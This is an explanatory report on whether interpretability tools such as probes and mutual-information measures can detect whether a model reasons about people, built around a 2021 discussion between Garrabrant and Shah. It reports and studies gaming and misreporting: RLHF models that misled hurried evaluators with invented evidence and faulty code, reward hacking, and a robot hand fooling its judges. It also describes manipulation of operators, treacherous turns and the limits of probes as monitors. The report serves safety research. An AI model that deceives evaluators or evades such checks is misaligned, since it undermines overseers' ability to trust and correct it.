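# Can interpretability tools reveal whether a trained model reasons about humans or only about physics?

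## What was proposed, and why would it matter?

Interpretability, which some researchers call transparency, is the part of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its insides as well as its outputs. Researchers would like to use it to learn what a network reasons about. For example, a system that designs fusion reactors might reason only about plasmas and magnets, or it might also use what it has learned about the engineers who will read its designs. In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, guessed that twenty years of hard work might let researchers tell these two cases apart. He saw no hope of making the finer distinction between a system that manipulates people and one that models them for legitimate reasons.

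### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A list of numbers goes in, encoding perhaps the words of a sentence or the positions of some particles, and passes through a series of layers, each with many units. A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total (a common rule turns negative totals into zero). In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

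a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are its weights, b is the constant and f is the rule. The result, a, is the unit's activation. One layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer's numbers are the output, for instance a score for every word that might come next. The networks behind chatbots have further machinery for moving information between words, but they too consist of weights that stay put once training ends and activations that change with every input.

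*Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) explains that a large language model has billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and that researchers don't know in advance which values will work. They start with random values and give the model a great deal of text and one objective, to predict the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the result to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without being able to explain how it works.

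An auditor who wants to know whether a payroll program takes account of employees' ages can search the source code for the place where a programmer wrote "age". A trained network has no such label to search for. If a running estimate of what a character believes helps to predict the next word of a novel, training will tend to produce weights that compute that estimate, in whatever form works and across whatever units are available.

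Researchers who have a model on their own machines can read every weight and record every activation, which Quanta Magazine likens to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on each neuron. They can also overwrite an activation and see how the output changes. These data still do not explain how the model works, and some experimental results are hard to interpret. Researchers may have strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, and then find that they can alter the model's knowledge of it by changing a different part. Sometimes they switch one component off and others perform its function instead.

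In this report, a representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and is used in later computation. A human model is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. A physics-only system, known as "STEM AI" in the literature of 2020 and 2021, is one whose makers intend it to reason about science or engineering without a human model.

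### The conversation of February 2021

Garrabrant made his guess on 28 February 2021, in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Eli Tyre of the Center for Applied Rationality moderated. The edited transcript appeared that August, when Bensinger (2021) published it as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability.)

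The proposal grew out of Garrabrant's complaint about where safety research was heading. He observed that most plans for controlling a very capable system belonged to one of two families, and that both led towards human models. One was Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. In IDA, developers train a system to imitate human experts who have AI helpers, then use the new system as the helper for the next round. The other was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, associated with Stuart Russell, in which the system starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns it by interacting with them. Garrabrant thought it plausible that both were mistakes. He gave what he called a moderate probability to a system with no human model being significantly easier to align, meaning easier to get to do what its operators intend. He gave a small but not negligible probability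 to such systems being useful enough to get the world safely through the arrival of advanced AI.

He brought up interpretability a few minutes in, to explain why he was so gloomy about overseeing systems that do model people. He thought that "maybe if we really try for the next 20 years or something", researchers could tell a model thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from a model thinking about humans. But he said, without hedging, that "we have no hope" of telling a model that is trying to manipulate a person from one that is doing IDA-style work in the legitimate way.

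Garrabrant's twenty-year figure, which taken literally runs to 2041, deserves little weight because it was an offhand estimate by someone pessimistic about the whole effort. He gave no milestones and only a rough idea of what the work might involve. He returned to the figure once, during questions from the audience, after predicting that training would produce "giant spaghetti code that we don't understand". A listener drew the natural conclusion that it would then be impossible to tell whether a system was thinking about agents at all. Garrabrant replied that he wanted to exaggerate a little less, and repeated his twenty-year "maybe". He said the work might mean coming to understand a concept nobody had yet defined, a measure of what a system's insides have in common with people, which could be used to see whether there were humans in the system. He compared this to checking whether the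 last layer of a credit-scoring network reveals applicants' race and then training the network until it does not, except that the tool for finding humans would have to be much better.

"Transparency" also had a loose meaning in that conversation. Shah asked whether it covered adversarial training (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, then training the misbehaviour away) and checks on what a system would have done in other circumstances, as well as inspection of the concepts a network has learned. Garrabrant said he had more or less meant everything that lets people do oversight. The pessimistic claim is therefore broader than a claim about reading activations, which makes it harder to defend.

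### Two senses of "close"

Garrabrant argues that the coarse distinction should be feasible and the fine one hopeless. The argument depends on what it means for one behaviour to be close to another.

Two years earlier, Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind had written that modelling humans is very close to manipulating them "in design space". This seems to mean that a small change, such as a programming error or some extra training, could turn a system that models humans into one that manipulates them. Garrabrant still believed this in 2021, but he had come to think that a different kind of closeness mattered more, namely how hard it is for an overseer who can look at the system's internals to tell the two behaviours apart.

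How easily two things can be told apart is a different measure from whether one will turn into the other. A tadpole is easy to tell from a frog but will turn into one. An edible mushroom will never turn into its poisonous lookalike, but the two can be very hard to tell apart, which is what matters to someone picking mushrooms.

Suppose a system drafts a long technical argument for a human reviewer, and its activations represent that the reviewer will get lost at step four. A helpful system would use this prediction to rewrite step four, while a manipulative one would use it to place a flawed inference there. Both systems make the same prediction about the reviewer, and most of the computation leading to it could be identical. An overseer who found the representation would learn that the system models its reader, but almost nothing about whether that is a problem. A system calculating the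 stresses in a bridge has no obvious need to represent a reviewer, so finding such a representation there would itself be informative.

Garrabrant therefore preferred to forbid all reasoning about people, not just manipulation, because he thought an overseer might be able to enforce that rule. The overseer would only need to distinguish reasoning about people from reasoning about physics. If legitimate modelling of people were allowed, the overseer would have to distinguish it from manipulation, and the two look alike inside the model. Airports banned large bottles of liquid from hand luggage for a similar reason. Their scanners could not tell water from liquid explosives, so the rule covered both.

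Such a rule forbids a great deal of harmless and useful reasoning. It also requires a way to check compliance, which is where interpretability tools would be used. Training a system on physics problems does not guarantee that it learns nothing about people, because people choose the problems, write them down and mark the answers. As Garrabrant described the procedure, somebody has to run the system, watch it, and confirm that it is not reasoning about humans. Without a tool that can do this, "physics-only" describes only the developers' intentions.

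### The transit planner

All this presupposes that a system without a human model is safer to begin with. The fullest case for that is the earlier piece, by Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced as an argument for giving priority to approaches that work well without human models. (By Garrabrant's account, he ranted at Kumar and Kumar wrote the post.)

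The main example is a city that wants a mass transit system. The developers have built a very capable AI and are fairly confident, though not certain, that it is safe. They run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger invented cities to see how it handles unfamiliar cases. It produces reasonable-looking designs, with metrics and supporting arguments. The developers must then decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

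Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far we can trust approval of an AI's design depends on whether the AI has a model of humans. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate what they get. Suppose people want a transit system that works, and a panel has limited time to review the AI's plans and approve or reject them. If the AI models trains and passenger flows but not the panel, its design can hardly win approval except through features the panel is right to like, or likes through an honest mistake. If the AI also models what panels approve of, it can use that to win approval, and a bad design that looks good may well be easier to produce than a good one.

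A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let g be the share of the system's designs that are good, t the share of good designs that the panel approves, and f the share of bad designs that it approves by mistake. Then the probability that an approved design is good is

P(good | approved) = g·t / (g·t + (1 − g)·f).

Suppose that 30 designs in 100 are good, and that the panel approves 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. It passes 24 good designs and 14 bad, so an approved design has a 63 per cent chance of being good. If the system then learns the panel's tastes, so that the panel passes 60 per cent of the bad designs, approvals rise from 38 to 66, which will look like progress. Only 24 of the approved designs are good, as before, so the chance that an approved design is good falls to 36 per cent. The panel's approval has become weaker evidence of a good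 design, even though the planner has got no worse at planning.

Kumar and Garrabrant say the city has lost an independent audit. They express the loss as a rise in the mutual information (roughly, the statistical overlap) between the system's outputs and the judgement of the people checking them. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material. The higher such a student scores, the less the score reflects anything except skill at passing that test.

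They concede that leaving out the human model does not remove the problem entirely, but they consider the remaining pressure weaker. If the panel spots a flaw, the developers will fix the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a version whose flaws the panel cannot see. This pressure acts once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can search for approval all the time.

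In 2019 the argument rested mostly on intuition. One part of it has since been tested directly, because f in the formula can be measured. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about seven billion parameters by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of adjusting a model towards outputs that people rate highly. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and compared their verdicts with the known correct verdicts.

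Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The rate at which evaluators passed wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one version of the question task, and the rate for wrong programs rose by 18 points. Part of the explanation, according to the evaluators, was that the question-answering model had begun to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that still passed all the tests they devised. The models were small, and the evaluators were hurried and would have caught more errors with unlimited time, but the transit panel is hurried too.

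These results do not establish that either model contained a representation of its judges. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, rather than using human verdicts, because they had found in a pilot study that evaluators typically write two or three simple tests. A model can learn to pass simple tests while failing hard ones without representing anything about the habits of computing students.

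*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells an older, simpler example of the same point. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two short video clips looked closer to success. The people saw the scene from a single camera, and the hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object. The controller could have learned this without representing a viewer, because positions along the line between the camera and the object earned reward and training reinforced them.

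In the robot experiment, the human model was in the training apparatus, which had learned to predict what the human judges would prefer. Kumar and Garrabrant define human models broadly enough to include this, so their argument covers the case. But someone who examined only the finished controller with an interpretability tool, found no trace of people in it and concluded that the judges could trust what they saw would have been wrong. An independent audit requires knowing both that the network contains no model of people and that nobody trained it to win the auditors' approval or to satisfy a proxy for that approval.

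There is some evidence that more blatant gaming goes along with modelling the evaluator. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment in which visible reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading) appeared only once a model also showed a measurable tendency to predict what its grader would accept. However, the grader was software rather than a person. Both the hacking and the prediction also began at a certain model size, so each may just be something that larger models do.

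### Bugs and manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument concerns mistakes. Developers may have a good theory of how to build a safe system and still implement it wrongly. An error changes how the system's behavior depends on its knowledge in ways nobody planned, so Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that knowledge not to be about people. Their toy example is a flipped sign, which makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, while one meant to satisfy human preferences would know in detail what people want and work against it. An outsider could also use an accurate record of what people value to extort something from the system by threatening those values.

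One kind of mistake a system could make is to manipulate its operators. A system with a good psychological model can work out what the operators will overlook and how they will react, which makes it much easier to hide activity from them, get past their security or talk them into things. A system without such a model might still have harmful aims, but it would be badly equipped to pursue them against people who were watching.

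They did not think any of this was decisive. Much of their post lists reasons why avoiding human models may be impractical, beginning with the question of what a system without them would be useful for. They also acknowledged that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. Their own example of a transit system is difficult to specify without mentioning passengers, because it is built for people to ride. They advised deciding early whether to model humans, because it should be done either very well or not at all.

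### Shah's answer

Shah agreed that a system which models people is in some sense close to manipulating them, that it is harder to oversee, and that plausibly nobody should build AI for the tasks that require the most human modelling. In a summary he wrote after the conversation, he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, though he saw this as largely separate from technical research.

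Shah and Garrabrant first disagreed about what determines how much a system models people. Shah thought it was mostly the task, and much less the training method, so one could use IDA to build an excellent physics system that knew little about humans. Garrabrant objected that in IDA the human experts supply answers and also judge how the system reached its own, so whatever they bring to that judgement will influence what the system learns. Shah granted the point, and said later in the conversation that he had not appreciated it when they began. He suggested that feedback on the reasoning might multiply the information about humans by ten for a physics system, a number he said he had made up, and might add one per cent for a marketing system.

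So human oversight tends to make a system think about people, but Shah did not conclude that developers should do without it. A system that gets feedback only on its results can reach them by any process, including some very alien ones, and Garrabrant agreed that this was a real danger of his own approach. Overseers who give human feedback on a system's reasoning can no longer insist that it never think about people, but without that feedback the system may reason in ways that nobody guided or understands.

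They disagreed most about how good oversight could become. Shah expected that a system trained with human feedback would learn something about people, but that oversight would still be good enough to keep it from manipulating them. He was hopeful about combining adversarial training, feedback on reasoning, and inspection of the network for signs of deception. Garrabrant suspected that their whole disagreement might come down to one of them being optimistic about transparency, in the broad sense, and the other not. That seems right, and it means his argument depends mostly on the second of his two claims. If overseers could learn to recognise manipulation directly, there would be much less reason to accept the drawbacks of banning every thought about people.

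Shah also doubted that the ban would hold as systems improved. He mostly accepted the safety argument for a system somewhat more capable than humans, because it would need a model of its operators to turn on them successfully. But he found the physics-only approach more frightening than the alternative for a vastly more capable system. Such a system might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the world outside its problems, including people, and it could learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant did not dispute this and said he would not want to rely on such systems forever.

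Shah estimated that the IDA route was more than 100 times as likely to work, taking everything into account, including whether each plan was feasible. He would have put the research effort into better oversight of systems that do model people. Garrabrant was not sure which approach carried more risk. He argued for the neglected one because he was not satisfied with any of the existing plans and wanted people to try several.

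## What would count as reasoning about people inside a network?

Overseers can enforce a rule against reasoning about people only if they know what to look for in the activations, and "reasoning about people" can mean several things. Take a network that predicts where a pedestrian will be in five seconds. Its activations may carry information about what she intends to do, even if nothing later in the network depends on it. The network may also use that information, so that altering it would change the prediction. Or the network may model her as an agent, tracking what she believes and what she wants and combining the two to predict where she will go.

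These claims need different tests. An overseer can test whether the information is present by trying to extract it from the activations, and whether the network uses it by changing it and watching the output. To test whether the network treats a pedestrian as an agent, the overseer changes what she could have seen or what she wants, and checks whether the prediction changes as her beliefs and goals would require.

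### Mutual information with people

In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant first considered whether a trained system contains information about humans at all. He pictured the system as a grey box, where an overseer could see some of its features. He said that checking for mutual information between the model and humans was about the most he expected transparency to manage, though he doubted that real tools would take quite that form.

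Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells you, on average, about another. The definition rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

U(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

(Textbooks write H instead of U, but H will stand for an intention below.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. Write U(X | A) for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows the activations A. Then

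I(X; A) = U(X) − U(X | A).

Suppose the pedestrian is equally likely to intend to step left or right. Call her intention H and her actual movement P. P matches H 90 per cent of the time; otherwise she stumbles or somebody blocks her way. Consider a network that stores only P, as a simple motion tracker would. Looking at the stored value reduces our uncertainty about H from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the network has 0.53 bits of mutual information with her intention even though it records only her movement.

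Donald Hobson, who was in the audience, raised this problem when he told Garrabrant that mutual information was too low a bar. Almost any instrument near people would clear it, including a seismometer next to a football stadium. Hobson suggested something closer to mutual information *conditional on* physics and other background facts about the universe. For the pedestrian, with her movement as the background, that is

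I(H; A | P) = U(H | P) − U(H | A, P).

The tracker now scores zero, because a copy of P tells nothing new to someone who already knows P. A network that stores H has 1 bit of mutual information with her intention, and 0.47 bits given P. Those 0.47 bits are the information about her intention that the physical record lacks, and they distinguish a network that stores her intention from one that stores only the record.

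Conditioning can also raise the score. Suppose a network stores only whether she failed to go where she meant to. You can't tell from that alone whether she meant to go left or right, so the mutual information is zero. But that fact and her movement together determine her intention, and the conditional score is 0.47 bits. An overseer who checked only the unconditional score would miss this information.

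The result depends heavily on what the background includes. The motion tracker seems to reason about people if the background includes too little, and no network does if it includes too much. A trained network's activations follow from its weights and its input, so if the background includes the whole input, the activations can add no information, whatever the network is doing. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on whether language models represent their own future outputs, accepts this for any deterministic model and therefore focuses on how a model organises and uses information already in the input.

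Language models preserve nearly all the information in their input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, two different texts almost never produce the same activations at the last word. They ran billions of comparisons on six models, found no two texts with the same activations, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations. A model that has just read *Middlemarch* therefore contains all the information about Dorothea's intentions that the novel does. The same is true of a model with random weights, because the theorem also covers untrained networks. Information about people is almost guaranteed to be present in a language model that reads about them, so an overseer learns almost nothing from finding it there.

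### The missing "logical" version

Garrabrant replied to Hobson that he had never meant mutual information as the actual measure. He used "logical mutual information" to name a still undefined concept that he hoped researchers would come to understand, and he expected the right check to share some of the intuition behind ordinary mutual information. Hobson later argued that ordinary mutual information would do, because a good deal of quantum randomness had shaped human psychology. Garrabrant objected that mutual information is intractable, and he agreed with another listener that it requires an underlying probability distribution.

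A theorem supports the complaint about tractability. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, showed that if you assume nothing about the distribution, the mutual information you can certify with confidence grows only as the logarithm of the number of samples, so each extra bit multiplies the number you need. If each bit only doubled it, certifying 50 bits would take about a quadrillion samples. This isn't a problem for one pedestrian's choice between left and right, which is at most one bit, but a rich model of how people think would contain far more than 50.

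A deeper problem with distributions is that mutual information measures how one uncertain thing varies with another, so it doesn't count working out the consequences of what is already settled. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games such as Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. The rules and the training algorithm take little space to write down and involve no human data, so standard information theory implies that the trained network has learned next to nothing. Finzi and colleagues reasonably regard that conclusion as missing the point.

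A system could learn about people in the same way. Suppose it worked out from physics and biology that any creature with a brain like ours gets tired and starts to miss things. This would be useful to know about its auditors, but it would score zero on Hobson's conditional measure because it follows from the background facts. His point about quantum noise applies to the accidents of human psychology, which nobody could deduce, but not to what a clever enough system could derive.

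Finzi and colleagues propose a quantity, epiplexity, by which AlphaZero does count as having learned something. Roughly, it is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. One crude way to estimate it is from how far and how slowly a model's error falls during training. This is a step towards what Garrabrant wanted, but epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed without separating out the structure that concerns people.

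### Information that a reader can use

An observer's limits also affect what it can find inside a single network. Suppose the pedestrian network takes a random bit K from some irrelevant part of its input and stores both K and H XOR K. (XOR compares two bits, giving 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.) Neither stored bit alone carries any information about her intention, but together they carry the full bit of mutual information, because H is 1 exactly when the stored bits differ.

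Now train a logistic probe to find it. Such a probe multiplies each stored bit by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that H is 1. There are four equally likely cases:

| H XOR K | K | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any weight that raises the score in the third row, where H is 1, raises it just as much in the second, where H is 0. The probe does best with both weights set to zero, so it outputs 50 per cent every time, as it would without the activations.

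Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this observation into a definition. Their own example is a pile of intercepted, encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, yet they are useless to anyone who cannot break it. So Xu and colleagues first fix a family V of allowed readers, where each reader f turns an observation a into a probability f[a](x) for every possible value x. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best reader in the family:

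U_V(X | A) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[a](x).

(Strictly it is a limit, in case no reader is quite the best.) Usable information is the improvement over the best guess that the family can make without seeing the activations:

I_V(A → X) = U_V(X) − U_V(X | A).

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible reader. With only logistic probes in V, the scrambled network has 0 bits of usable information about her intention. A reader that divided the four cases with one straight line and learned a separate probability for each side would get 0.31 bits, and a small neural network would get the full 1 bit.

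Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as decryption does, and a network's layers can make a fact easier to read without adding to what was in the input. The definition also handles deterministic processes better than ordinary mutual information does. Xu and colleagues tested it on videos of handwritten digits moving by fixed rules, where ordinary mutual information is the same for every pair of frames. For a limited predictor, nearby frames were more informative than distant ones, and the estimates were good enough to put frames that were close together in order. For simple families of predictors, the estimate also converges at a manageable rate. When Hobson suggested computable approximations to mutual information, Garrabrant answered that there was more to say about which approximations to use. Measuring usable information requires choosing one explicitly, by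 specifying the family of predictors.

### What a successful probe proves

Choosing the probe that reads a network's activations is difficult, and language researchers have disagreed about how to do it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might score well by learning the task itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they assigned an arbitrary tag to every word in the vocabulary and trained probes to predict those tags instead. ELMo could not have encoded the arbitrary tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

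A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the made-up ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the more complex one, whose high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. An equivalent test for models of humans would assign each character in a set of stories an arbitrary "belief". If a probe learned those nearly as well as the real beliefs, it might just be memorising a label for each name. Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends treating low selectivity as a sign that it is unclear what the probe has exploited.

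Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought this was backwards. In their view a probe estimates mutual information, and any probe gives a lower bound:

I(X; A) ≥ U(X) − (the probe's average surprise).

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" argues that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, because it gives a tighter bound on the information in a representation. The paper claims there is "no difference" between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the structure. It also objects to the control task, which a probe could do well on by memorising alone, and asks why a probe should be penalised for memorising when so much of knowing a language is memory.

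But Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that we would learn about language and nothing about the network from a perfect probe, because activations preserve the sentence and so contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Their experiments supported this. They compared BERT, which takes account of context, with a system that gives each word the same numbers wherever it appears. On parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it did 4 per cent worse. True mutual information could not be lower for BERT, because its activations also reveal which word it is. Even their powerful probes were therefore measuring how easy the information was to extract, and they called for a rigorous account of what makes extraction easy.

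One answer is the description-length method of Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, which measures how long a message you need to convey the right labels to someone who has the activations, including the description of the probe. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that real and arbitrary tags gave similar accuracies at one layer, 97.5 and 91.9 per cent, but the real tags needed 85 kilobits and the arbitrary ones 470. Arbitrary tags need a longer message because the probe has to memorise them.

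Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, took the other route and dropped mutual information as the goal. They trained one probe on a baseline, such as the identity of the word, and another on the baseline together with the activations, then credited the network with the difference in performance. This turns Hobson's amendment into a practical experiment. For the pedestrian, the baseline would be her position and speed, and the experiment would measure how much adding the activations improves the probe's prediction of her intention. The method can change the conclusion. Information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, when measured by the ordinary comparison. The conditional comparison shows that only the part supplied by the word itself fades, while what the network got from context persists much deeper.

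For an overseer, Hewitt's side has the stronger argument, because the question is whether the network has turned raw input into something like "she means to go left", and mutual information cannot measure that. Pimentel and colleagues are right, though, that a weak probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent. In the scrambled example, one more hidden layer in the network itself could recover her intention. Xu and colleagues found that when features were trained to conceal sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, from one kind of classifier, other kinds could often still extract them. Garrabrant's credit-scoring network, trained to hide race, has the same weakness.

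### Whether the network uses it

Even if a well-controlled probe finds the pedestrian's intention, the network may not use it. To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, Yanai Elazar and colleagues in 2021 erased the directions in activation space that the probe relied on, erased an equal number of random directions for comparison, and measured the damage to the model's behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

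More recent results agree. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied small networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many facts about the puzzle, but deleting the directions they used did about as little harm as deleting random ones. In *Decodability is not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a nine-billion-parameter model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They took an established probe for truth and split what it read into separate features. They then compared the 100 features the probe weighted most with the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, and only 12 were on both lists. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for an equal number of features only on the probe's list and 1 per cent for random ones. When they repeated the experiment on five resamples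 of the data, the figures were 10.5, 5.9 and 1.0 per cent, a smaller difference but in the same order. So part of what a probe reads may be real information that the model hardly uses.

Interventions can also miss information that a model uses. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) showed a language model five examples of a simple task, such as putting words into capitals, and let it infer what to do next. A probe could identify the task every time from the activations at the last example. Overwriting those activations with ones from a different task never made the model switch tasks, at any of its 28 layers. Overwriting the activations at all the examples together, at the right layer, made it switch 96 per cent of the time for the most compatible pair of tasks, though the average over all 56 pairs was below 17 per cent. The model kept copies of the task information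 at different examples, so an overseer who edited only one copy and saw no effect might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the information.

Whether a model uses information also depends on the task. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information to perform a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes the concept less general. That may be a fair complaint in philosophy, but the tie to a task is useful to an overseer. A language model might draw on its knowledge of people to write dialogue but not to calculate stresses in a bridge, and Garrabrant's rule concerns the bridge calculation.

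### Treating someone as an agent

If flipping the stored intention changes the pedestrian's predicted position, the network uses that information. It still might not represent her as an agent. Drivers use a car's indicator to predict where the car will go without attributing beliefs to the indicator, and the network could likewise use the stored intention only as a cue that predicts movement.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made a related distinction precise. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that we explain some things mechanically, such as planets, and others by their beliefs and goals, such as animals. In the formal version, a device is something you describe by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is something you describe by what it optimises. Bayes' rule then says how far the behaviour favours one description over the other:

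P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)].

Orseau and colleagues applied this to an object moving around a toy grid. An overseer could apply it to a network's predictions about a person, to check whether the network predicts her as it would a device or an agent.

The informative cases are those where the agent description and the device description lead to different predictions. Suppose the pedestrian left her umbrella in a café, a colleague has since taken it to the office without telling her, and it starts to rain. A network that only tracks where things are should predict that she goes to the office, and one that has learned her routine should predict the station. One that models her as an agent should predict the café, because she wants the umbrella and believes it is there. If the colleague texts her that it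 has moved, the prediction should switch to the office. If the rain stops, the text should no longer affect the prediction. If each of the network's predictions in three independent cases is four times as probable under the agent description as under the device description, the odds shift by a factor of 64 in favor of the agent description.

The transit planner shows why forbidding only this last kind of reasoning would be too narrow. Kumar and Garrabrant give as an example of a human model an accurate predictor of whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a predictor would be enough to spoil the audit, even with no concept of what the panel believes. Beliefs matter more for the other danger they describe, manipulation of the operators. A rule meant to cover both dangers has to forbid using information about people, whether or not the system treats them as agents.

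### Cases near the line

Such a rule covers many models that look harmless. A planner can treat passengers as a fluid that flows through each station at a certain rate per hour. This model uses information about people but doesn't attribute aims or beliefs to them. Traffic engineers also use models in which each driver picks the route that seems quickest. Those drivers have simple aims and beliefs, and a planner can move from the first kind of model to the second by adding a little detail.

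Keeping information about people out of puzzles is harder than it looks. Kumar and Garrabrant note that puzzles carry the most information about whoever set them when people have adapted them from problems they care about. A student learns that the answers to exam questions tend to be whole numbers and that the examiner has supplied every fact for a reason. A network could learn and use the same patterns, which would count as using information about people even if it had no notion of an examiner. One could test for this by giving the network randomly generated problems, with irrelevant facts and answers that aren't whole numbers, and measuring how much its performance drops.

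Reasoning about agents in general is the hardest case to classify. A listener asked Garrabrant and Shah how they would classify decision theory, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should choose. Decision theory need not mention humans, but the listener doubted that this made it safe, because a system that understood agency might recognize whoever was running it as an agent and attack them without knowing they were human.

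Garrabrant thought that reasoning about agents in general was "already scary, but not as scary". He was more worried that it might be unavoidable, because a system might need to think in terms of agents to do anything very powerful. He described this as a gap in his understanding. Shah, without endorsing the approach, thought that if developers exclude every type of reasoning a system could use to plan a treacherous turn, they should probably exclude reasoning about agents in general. In a treacherous turn, a system cooperates until it can act against its operators.

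That seems right, but it has two uncomfortable consequences. First, the information measures can't be used to enforce it, because a theorem about ideal agents is true whatever people happen to be like and so has no mutual information with any of them. Only a test for whether the network treats something as an agent could detect such a theorem. Second, it would disqualify some of the examples that make physics-only systems look feasible. A strong Go program chooses its move by considering how an opponent who is trying to win would reply, yet Garrabrant had offered a Go program as something that plainly need not model humans.

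## How do the tools read a network's contents?

Suppose a language model receives this prompt: "A block slides from rest down a frictionless ramp 5 metres high. How fast is it moving at the bottom? The examiner has forty scripts left to mark and a train to catch." By conservation of energy, the speed is v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.8 × 5), or about 9.9 metres per second, regardless of who marks the answer. An overseer would like to know whether the model has inferred that the examiner is impatient, a word the prompt never uses, and whether this affects the answer, for instance by making the model leave out its working.

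The model reads the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. The overseer might copy the list for the last token of the prompt, halfway through the layers. We call this copy the activation a.

### Linear probes

To build a probe for impatience, the overseer needs labelled examples. She might write a thousand physics questions, half with a hurried examiner and half with one who has the afternoon free, run the model on each, and save the activation at the same layer and position. She then fits a logistic probe, as in the pedestrian example:

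p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where w·a is the weighted sum of the numbers in a. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for the hurried examiners and low for the others. The overseer scores the probe on questions she held back, by its accuracy or by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random hurried example above a random unhurried one (0.5 is guessing). For the ramp question it returns one number, such as 0.93.

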